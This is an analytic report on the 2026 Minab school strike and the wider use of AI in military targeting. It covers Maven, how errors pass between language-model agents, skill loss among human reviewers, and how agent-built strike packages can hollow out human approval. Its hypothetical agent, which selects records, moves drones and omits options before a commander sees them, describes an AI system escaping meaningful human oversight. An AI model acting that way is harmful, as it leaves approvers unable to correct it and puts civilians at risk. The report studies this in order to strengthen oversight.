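Counts of the dead differ. The prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). That figure comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also gives 156, while Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and the *New York Times* reported at least 175 dead in March.

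The *Times* also reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). AP's *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war* noted that month that the outdated data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

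The United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility by then. Officials said the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the election at the earliest.

The database, known as MIDB, weakened the later checks. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. According to an April 2026 doctrine document that Bloomberg reviewed, it is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A school mislabeled as a military site can therefore be missing from the no-strike list for the same reason it appears on the target list, and comparing the two lists won't expose the mistake.

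Two other steps could have brought in new evidence. One was vetting, an optional recheck of a target that includes any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official called skipping it before the first day of a campaign "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, so either staff didn't vet this one or the vetting didn't correct the label.

The other was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. These reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. A review might still have missed the school, but the specialists would have started with a different question from the targeting staff's, namely which civilians and civilian buildings were nearby.

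### What is known about AI's part in Minab

People labelled the site as military years before the war, and no public evidence shows that a vision model or a language model misclassified the school. AI was used later, on the target lists. According to officials involved in the investigation, Maven helped staff finish in several minutes much of the work that used to take hours. This left less time to wonder about any one building, although the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day would have strained staff whatever software they used.

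The officials also said some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the company is right about its contract, the staff could have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it.

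This is hard to reconcile with the warnings about old data that, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored. The two accounts could both be true if a warning attached to a database record didn't appear in Maven, or if senior commanders saw it and junior staff didn't. A better warning would help in the first case but not in the second.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, software could probably have made a similar check before the war.

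More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the identification. News reports suggest that AI passed on a human error and gave some staff false reassurance. The reports don't establish what a language model contributed, or whether anyone looked at a current picture of the building before approving the strike.

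### Kabul and Kunduz

People have passed errors along in the same way without any agents. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they believed Islamic State would use in an attack. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an attacker. They read his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing. A US strike then killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

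Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He also said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike.

Unlike at Minab, the label was only hours old and the crews had plenty of fresh evidence. But they interpreted each new observation in light of the label, so the extra video did little to test it. In the formula, $c_k$ can be close to zero even when a check uses new images, if the person viewing them has already decided what they show.

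The attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that November that the gunship's crew had taken off without a full briefing and that some of the aircraft's electronics had failed. By his account, Afghan forces wanted an attack on a Taliban-held building, but the coordinates directed the aircraft's sensors to an open field. The crew therefore looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital.

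Two pieces of evidence could still have revealed the crew's mistake. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the sensors pointed to the right building, but the crew kept to the visual identification. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on a no-strike list, but nobody there matched the coordinates to the list in time.

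An agent could have compared those coordinates with the list in well under a second, which is a strong argument for automating that check. It would have caught the crew's error at Kunduz because the list was right, but at Minab the central record itself was wrong.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether AI makes such errors more common. The nearest thing to a broader comparison is a November 2026 study by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, with *The Intercept*. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven's computer-vision software arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

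| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row implies roughly 9 harmful strikes before and 31 after. A difference in rates that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

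The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Since the designation came nine months before Maven, the "before" period mixes the old rules with the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would reduce the problem but leave even fewer strikes to compare.

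The counts have their own weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. That archive page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 for four years, which is more than the archive's minimum for the whole period, so the study may include strikes with weaker attribution.

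Official figures are not a good alternative. US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia by February 2020, although its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone, according to The Intercept (2020).

Manson reports in her book that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures aren't specific to Somalia, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but a study with these limits would have trouble detecting a moderate reduction and can't show that Maven caused the increase.

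Strike-by-strike disclosure could reveal errors that statistics on detection accuracy miss. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which an accuracy statistic would count as a success, and the error lay in treating it as a threat.

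In 2024, a Central Command official publicly credited Maven with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. If the military disclosed Maven's role and civilian casualties for every strike, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with those that didn't.

### How errors spread among language-model agents

Laboratory tests can isolate the effect of an early mistake because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a model's own earlier output or in the user's message. On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures, which suggests that the models could find the errors but didn't do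 so by default.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many steps. The models, including the larger ones, became more likely to err when their record of earlier steps contained errors. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

Handing the work to another agent helps in some arrangements. In a 2025 paper on the resilience of multi-agent systems, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in teams that wrote code, solved maths problems, translated and judged texts. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others who could talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures, one of which was a one-way chain. Teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors when an extra agent inspected messages and agents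 could challenge one another.

Yubin Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage for supervision in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, agents that worked separately without checking one another amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them.

A second model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the checking agent from another supplier is sensible, but doesn't make its errors independent of the first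 agent's.

These results support the mechanism much better than they support any error rate for targeting. Most of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may catch more errors. The tasks also gave the agents a fair chance, since they could find a wrong sum or a faulty line of code by checking the work itself. A stale label can be consistent with everything else in the folder, because staff wrote the rest of the folder from it. The document-search tests by Xiao and Yu in 2026, in which a user's wrong suggestion made some models find less contrary evidence, are closer to that situation.

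In a direct test, researchers would plant known errors in simulated target folders, including old labels contradicted by an image elsewhere in the system. They would then count how many errors reached the approver when agents, human staff or both handled the folders.

### What breaks a cascade

A source is independent if it could have been right when the label was wrong. At Minab, the analyst's note and a current satellite image both met that test. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person. Language-model agents could extend the check to local news or a school's website.

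How staff phrase the question also matters. An agent asked to confirm that a site is a naval facility starts with the same assumption as the drone crews in Kabul. Staff would do better to give it only the coordinates, ask what is there, and have ordinary software compare the answer with the label. A rule that at least one source must not come from AI, as one US bill proposes, wouldn't be enough by itself, since people created the Minab label.

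Records also need expiry dates, because a correct label can become wrong when a site's use changes. If 1% of sites changed use each year, about 68 of 1,000 labels would be wrong after seven years. The expiry date should depend on when someone last verified the site's use, and an agent must not be able to reset it by rewriting a summary. CNN's account suggests that a warning isn't enough under pressure, so an expired record should stop a target from advancing until someone checks the record or a named commander overrides the block.

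This would take a lot of staff time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets. Commands would have to do most of this work before a war, starting with the sites they expect to strike first.

Finally, the uncertainty should be passed on with the label. Suppose a vision model gives an 80% chance that a vehicle is military. Assuming it is, an analyst gives a 90% chance that it belongs to a missile unit. Assuming both judgments are right, an agent gives a 90% chance that the unit is preparing to fire. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, but an approver who sees only the last figure will think it is 90%.

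Each confidence value also needs a reference to its original source, so that software counts three summaries of one report as a single source. Many old records have no confidence value, and an agent shouldn't invent one. For a site like the one in Minab, the approver would learn more from "naval facility; based on seven-year-old imagery; no later confirmation" than from any percentage.

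## What do analysts lose when they no longer perform the steps themselves?

Software can block a target whose record has expired, but somebody then has to examine the site and decide what it is. If agents have assembled the target files for the past year, that person may have read hundreds of finished files in that time without building one.

People who monitor a process tend to understand it less well than people who carry it out, and are slower to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and have studied it for decades, mostly in aircraft, power stations and factories. An analyst who lacks an understanding of one particular case can often regain it with a few hours' reading. Losing the skill of piecing cases together is more serious, because that skill takes much longer to rebuild.

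Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, divides situation awareness into three levels. The school in Minab can illustrate each:

1. **Perception** is noticing the relevant facts. An analyst sees a new wall and a football pitch in a satellite image.
2. **Comprehension** is understanding what the facts mean together. The building no longer belongs to the naval base.
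3. **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. Iran's school week starts on Saturday, so the building will be full of children on a Saturday morning.

A person can perceive a fact without understanding it. One of Endsley's examples is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to a presentation at the National Academies, automation reduces awareness in two ways. Some people stop looking at the process and don't notice a failure. Others notice it but don't understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

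### The hardest cases with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem can grow as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including the unusual cases. Unusual cases need more skill than average, but operators get less practice because the computer handles the routine ones.

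Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator who takes over clumsily can make a process swing above and below its target. Target files have no equivalent of that, but her points about thinking apply well to analysts:

- Operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They needed the predictions and decisions that they would build from the readings, as well as the readings themselves. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.
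- People develop a working knowledge of a process only by using what they know and finding out whether it was effective. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this.
- The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by hand, and the system benefits from their skill. Their successors won't have it.

One reason for caution about early trials of agents is that most staff who now review an agent's work learned targeting without one, so they may catch errors that staff who join in five years would miss.

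Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor a computer chosen to make decisions because it made them better than they did. Nobody can check such decisions in real time, so the person can only judge whether they look acceptable. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. An analyst could likewise tick a box marked "imagery reviewed" on a target package without taking in what the imagery shows.

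*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and finds that these problems remain even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Greater reliability can even make them worse. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

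Suppose a reviewer reads 20 files a day from an agent that makes an error in one file in ten. The reviewer meets two errors a day and has reason to keep looking. With a better agent that makes an error in one file in 500, the reviewer meets one about every 25 working days. Total errors will almost certainly be lower with the better agent, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

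### What the experiments found

An experiment published in 1995 tested this effect on a car-navigation task, giving participants different amounts of control over an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. After the system failed, people with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to decide. Those who had worked with automation still noticed the basic facts but understood them less well. The researchers attributed this to participants receiving an answer instead of working through the problem. Someone reviewing a finished target file is in a similar position.

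*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times for a minute at a time. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments and the researchers asked the student what was happening.

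| Arrangement | Who devises the options | Who chooses | Who carries out the choice | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most missed boxes |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer, from a queue | Many boxes handled, but poor recovery after failures |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person, from the computer's options | Computer | Among the fewest missed boxes |
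| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest missed boxes and better understanding, but poor recovery |

Kaber and Endsley think the students who queued boxes in advance were concentrating on future tasks and so paid less attention to the current failure. An officer who approves a long list of strikes for the evening might likewise miss a change in one of them.

The result on understanding fits the out-of-the-loop account less well. Students understood priorities and progress better in several arrangements where the computer made or shared the choice. When they had to choose, plan and monitor together, they probably had too little time to look at the screen. Taking work away from an overloaded person can therefore improve their understanding. The fuller report of this research, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999),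 also found that automating the execution of a task helped in normal operation but harmed recovery.

The experiment can't show how skill fades over months, because each trial lasted ten minutes. Results from single experiments also vary, so a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. It ranked each study's conditions from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the ranking of the results. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when there is no overall relationship.

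| What the studies measured | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down completely | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | −0.24 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and, less consistently, lower workload, but also with worse awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. Tau measures how consistently the results follow the ranking, not how large the effects were.

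The pattern was stronger in six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions. The average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The authors concluded that people are much more vulnerable to an automation failure when they no longer choose the action. If so, there is an important boundary between an agent that answers questions about a vehicle and one that drafts the options for striking it. The conclusion is plausible, since choosing makes people think about consequences. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two studies, because the other four don't seem to have measured performance after a complete breakdown.

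An agent can also produce a wrong file that looks like a correct one, so nobody knows they need to take over. A command may lose the agent entirely if an enemy cuts the network or the supplier withdraws. The 2026 federal order to stop using Claude showed that a command can also lose a model for political reasons.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a division of work closer to targeting, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with this partial automation than with full automation, which supports keeping the release decision with the pilot. But the response times don't show whether a pilot would notice that the computer had identified the wrong target.

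Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in real workplaces, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tests. In a 2020 study of professional operators in a nuclear power simulator, they didn't find the expected trade-off. Findings on partly automated driving also conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often, while others didn't. The laboratory evidence gives good reason to test for a loss of understanding among targeting staff, but it can't show how large any loss would be.

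### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known military case is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify threats and fire missiles with little human input. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

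In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to give it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but in recognising generic threats, not in spotting false alarms. It also judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

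In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The commander apparently meant only to prepare for a launch, but the system was in automatic firing mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made some sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly. But in the 2003 war Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The main difficulty was recognising friendly aircraft, and the crews had little practice at questioning how the system labelled them.

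The Army had reason to expect trouble. Nine years before the shootdowns, its research institute published John Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who also studied the system for the Army afterwards, criticised training that relied on drills instead of developing judgement, and unquestioning trust in the automation.

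The Patriot cases don't isolate the effect of lost skill, because faulty identification, poor communications and very short decision times all contributed. Most targeting analysts also have much more than a minute to decide. But the cases show that formal qualification isn't enough if training leaves out situations in which the machine is wrong.

### Skill loss in medicine and software work

Recent studies of AI users distinguish between the risk that experienced workers will lose a skill and the risk that new workers will never acquire it.

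A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence for the first effect. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study covered only examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

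The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and it came within a few months. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of it. The closest equivalent in targeting is an imagery analyst who has relied on a vision model's yellow boxes and then has to search an image without them.

For the second effect, Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment, published through Anthropic as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and half could use an AI assistant. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, and in a quiz soon afterwards it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails.

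Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so the gap in scores may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The experiment covered one short session, so it did not measure effects over a career. It is most relevant to new analysts, who could use an agent to question their own reasoning about a site or accept the file it produces.

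No published experiment appears to test whether intelligence or targeting analysts lose skill after months of work with agents. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* suggests a starting point. It gave each of 72 participants one level of automation in a collision-detection system and compared their awareness and their success at detecting collisions. A targeting version could assign each analyst to spend six months building files by hand, correcting an agent's drafts or reviewing finished files. Everyone would then build files without an agent, for sites whose true use the organisers knew. The organisers would also need to test the analysts at the start, to distinguish lost skill from skill they never had.

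### What a reviewer of a finished file never learns

By building a target file by hand, an analyst learns things that normally never reach the page:

| Work by hand | What the analyst learns | What the finished file usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the records | Which databases had nothing, and which disagreed | The records that supported the conclusion |
| Matching names and positions | That two nearby sites have similar names | One name and one set of coordinates |
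| Comparing images over several years | When the site changed, and what an ordinary day there looks like | One or two clear images |
| Weighing conflicting reports | How close the decision was | The decision |
| Writing the summary | Which sentence was hard to support | A paragraph that reads smoothly throughout |

An agent's designers can include some of the middle column in the package by adding a log of empty searches, conflicting records and earlier images. If the reviewer has time to read the log, it restores much of the picture of a single case.

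A reviewer can't learn what is normal from a log. An analyst who has followed fifty naval bases through years of images knows roughly what such places look like, so a football pitch beside one building may seem odd before the analyst can say why. A reviewer who sees only the images an agent selected as evidence for a target gets a biased sample and may never develop that sense. Even if those images include the pitch, the reviewer might not question it.

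Doing the work by hand also prompts analysts to ask for help. An analyst who can't decide between two conflicting records may phone a colleague who knows the town. An agent can resolve the same conflict in a second without consulting that colleague.

### Manual work, freed time and rotation

People who do the work by hand also make serious errors, as they did at Minab and Kabul. Tired analysts skip records and copy old text. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, lists fatigue, high workload and lost awareness among the problems of long periods of manual control. If an agent makes far fewer errors than people working by hand, some loss of human skill may be acceptable.

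The second argument for agents is that they free time for checking, which depends on how many targets the command wants. Suppose ten analysts each have six hours a day for target files, and a file takes three hours to build by hand. They can build 20 a day. If an agent drafts the files and the number stays at 20, the analysts have three hours to check each one. If the number rises to 1,000, they have 3.6 minutes. The push to use Maven for faster targeting makes the higher number more likely in a war, and a 20-person cell has few spare people to slow the pace.

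Checking an agent's work well can take nearly as much work as doing the job. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. To test an agent's identification properly, an analyst has to find independent evidence, which is much of the original job. A check that takes only a small fraction of the time the original job would take may not test the identification very thoroughly.

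The third reply is to keep people doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. They may welcome it. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) examine a more flexible version, in which control moves between person and machine over time to manage workload. Someone or something then has to decide when to switch, a question Clamann studied.

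If the ten analysts above reserved a tenth of their time, they could build two files a day by hand, or about one per analyst every five working days. The analyst should build the file from the coordinates without seeing the agent's draft, and then compare the two. This provides practice and fresh evidence about a real target, and it tracks how often the agent and a person disagree.

Practice builds skill only if people find out when they were wrong. Targeting analysts often don't find out, even when they do every step by hand, because damage assessment may confirm that a bomb hit the building without establishing who was inside. Commands would therefore need to add past cases with known answers to analysts' practice, including friendly, civilian and outdated sites that an agent has mislabelled. Bainbridge warned that simulations can't cover unknown faults, so the cases should teach general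 ways of investigating a strange file instead of a list of familiar mistakes.

No study has established how much manual work an analyst needs to stay competent, and one file a week is only a guess. A command could test its analysts every few months and assign more manual work if their scores fell. It would also have to protect the time for this work during a war, when a commander who needs more targets will be tempted to use it for something else.

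## Where is the human decision when a strike package arrives ready for approval?

Practice at building target packages by hand helps a reviewer notice an unusual one, but only if the reviewer still has something to decide. By the time a commander opens a finished package, an agent may have chosen which vehicles to report, where to point the drone's sensors, which records to rely on and which weapons to propose.

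### One launcher, three ways to prepare the strike

The table below uses the earlier example of the suspected launcher in the barn near the farmhouse. It covers the process from the satellite image that first shows a long vehicle entering the barn to the damage assessment. Each cell lists who chooses, who checks and what the next person sees, in that order. The manual column simplifies the joint targeting procedure, and the agent column is hypothetical.

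| Step | Manual staff work | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cue | Analyst; supervisor; the image and a note on it | Analyst; supervisor; the image and a drafted note | Agent, using a preset cutoff; nobody; a short list of vehicles |
| Identification | Analyst; second analyst; a folder that includes conflicting reports | Analyst; second analyst; the folder and a summary of it | Agent; analyst who confirms the label; "launcher" and a few images |
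| Further looks | Collection manager; operations staff; a schedule of looks granted and refused | The same | Agent, under preset priorities; nobody at the time; what the drone found |
| Options and weapon | Planners and weaponeer; operations officer; options that their authors can explain | Planners, with drafted ideas; weaponeer; much the same | Agent; planner; three ranked options |
| Civilian harm and law | Trained analyst; lawyer; an estimate with its assumptions, and legal advice | The same, with some drafted text | Agent, which picks the inputs; analyst and lawyer; a final estimate and a legal paragraph |
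| Approval | Commander; staff at the briefing; a signed order | The same | Commander; lawyer who has the same package; an order that the agent forwards |
| Strike | Crew; targeting staff over a live link; a mission report | The same | Crew; software that compares the data; a mission report |
| Damage assessment | Analyst; second analyst; the damage, the doubts and advice on another strike | The same, with some drafted text | Agent; analyst; "target destroyed" |

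The chat assistant changes less than one might expect. It can leave a doubt out of a summary, but the analyst chose the question, can open the original reports and has to carry out the next step. The agent changes much more, as the three tests for a decision point (information, time and power) show:

| Step | Manual work or chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First cue | Passes, though an analyst may miss the vehicle | Fails: nobody sees the vehicles left off the list |
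| Identification | Passes | Has power, but only the information the agent selected |
| Further looks | Passes | Fails: the drone has moved before anyone could object |
| Options and weapon | Passes | Has power, but can't see the discarded options |
| Civilian harm and law | Passes if staff have time | Passes only if reviewers see the inputs and the earlier runs |
| Approval | Has power, and can question the staff who did the work | Has power, but information depends on the package and time on the queue |
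| Strike | Has power, but little information and perhaps seconds | The same |
| Damage assessment | Has information and time, but no power over this strike | The same, with less information if the agent chose the images |

A military could automate the two steps that fail outright and still truthfully say that a person approves every strike. The same is true of the promise that Agent Network doesn't select targets.

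The identification row depends on how carefully the analyst confirms the label. CSIS describes validating an AI label in Maven as quick and straightforward. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that, in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts. With software of that quality, an analyst who confirmed labels without looking would let many errors through. The figures are old and describe detections, so they don't show that 40% of the targets in a strike list are wrong.

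Joining systems also removes informal checks, as electronic transfer already did for strike crews. Cameron Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The number of errors those people caught is unknown.

### Choices made before the launcher appears

Other people made many of the missing choices weeks earlier. Suppose 1,000 vehicles move overnight and ten of them are launchers. With a strict cutoff for flagging possible launchers, the software reports 12 vehicles, including six launchers. With a looser one, it reports 60, including nine launchers. Whoever sets the cutoff decides whether to miss three more launchers or give analysts 45 more harmless vehicles to examine. That person has the time and power to make this choice, but makes it without knowing anything about this barn.

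People make some of the decisions before a strike package arrives, when they choose the system's settings. The commander's staff rank launchers above other targets, an administrator decides whether the agent may move a drone without human approval, and an engineer decides that the screen will show three options. Artillery software also moved choices earlier when staff began entering their preferences in advance. These settings are human decisions, but they apply to a class of cases, so their quality depends on how well the people who chose them predicted those cases.

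Other choices are not made by any person. The staff ranked launchers first, and the administrator let the agent move drones. Neither decided to leave the farmhouse unobserved after dark, but the two settings together have that effect when only one drone is available. The agent may also choose which of two conflicting records to trust and when to stop looking.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This distinction works well for the release of a weapon but is harder to apply to the barn case, where the agent only supports the commander at each step but has decided nearly everything the commander will read. Staff used to decide most of it, but the commander could question them.

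### What the approver can do

The package for the barn contains three options, all of them attacks: a large bomb at night, a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse, and a missile from a drone. It doesn't include waiting until dark, watching for another hour or leaving the barn alone, so the commander has to think of those alternatives. Generating more options doesn't help if they are all strikes, even if software produces hundreds per problem, as it did in DASH-2.

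The screen's default also affects the decision. If the software preselects the top-ranked option, accepting it takes one click, while choosing another means reading the comparison. A designer could even have the software forward the package unless someone objects within five minutes, so a strike would count as approved if the approver was on the phone and missed it. The package can also omit facts that would have changed the commander's mind, such as the unobserved farmhouse or an earlier casualty estimate of six.

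Refusing a strike creates work and risks that approving it doesn't. The commander may have to write a reason, find an analyst and wait for a drone, and the launcher may leave or fire in the meantime. Fear of blame could encourage either decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, which should encourage a nervous approver to refuse. In a war, though, refusing may bring more blame. Everyone will know who refused the strike if the launcher kills soldiers that evening, whereas if the bomb kills a family, investigators may take months to establish it, and the responsibility will be spread over the software, the analysts and the lawyer.

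A strike package could make it easier for a commander to refuse by listing, beside the three strikes, the option of looking again after dark with 40 minutes of drone time. The commander could then compare a delay with an attack without having to organise the delay first.

### What a thousand targets a day implies

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one person approving them in sequence, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each. This number is easy to misuse because many people can approve strikes in parallel, and staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand. A fuller calculation is

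$$t = \frac{3600\,A\,H\,(1-r)}{N}$$

where $t$ is the average number of seconds per package, $A$ is the number of approvers, $H$ is the hours each spends on review, $r$ is the share of packages they refuse, and $N$ is the number of targets struck that needed a review that day. The inputs below are invented, apart from the 1,000 targets:

| Assumptions | Average time per package |
|---|---|
| One approver for 24 hours, no refusals | **86 seconds** |
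| Ten approvers for ten hours each, no refusals | 6 minutes |
| The same ten, but 800 targets already had approval | **30 minutes** |
| The same ten reviewing everything and refusing half | 3 minutes |

The pace alone therefore doesn't show that anyone reviewed targets hastily. But a target approved before the war could still have been reviewed badly. Staff had prepared the Minab site in advance, and its label was years out of date.

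The later pace was slower. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. At that average of 500 a day, a single approver would have just under three minutes for each strike, and the time per package may be far shorter during busy hours. One target can take several strikes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the first day's count.

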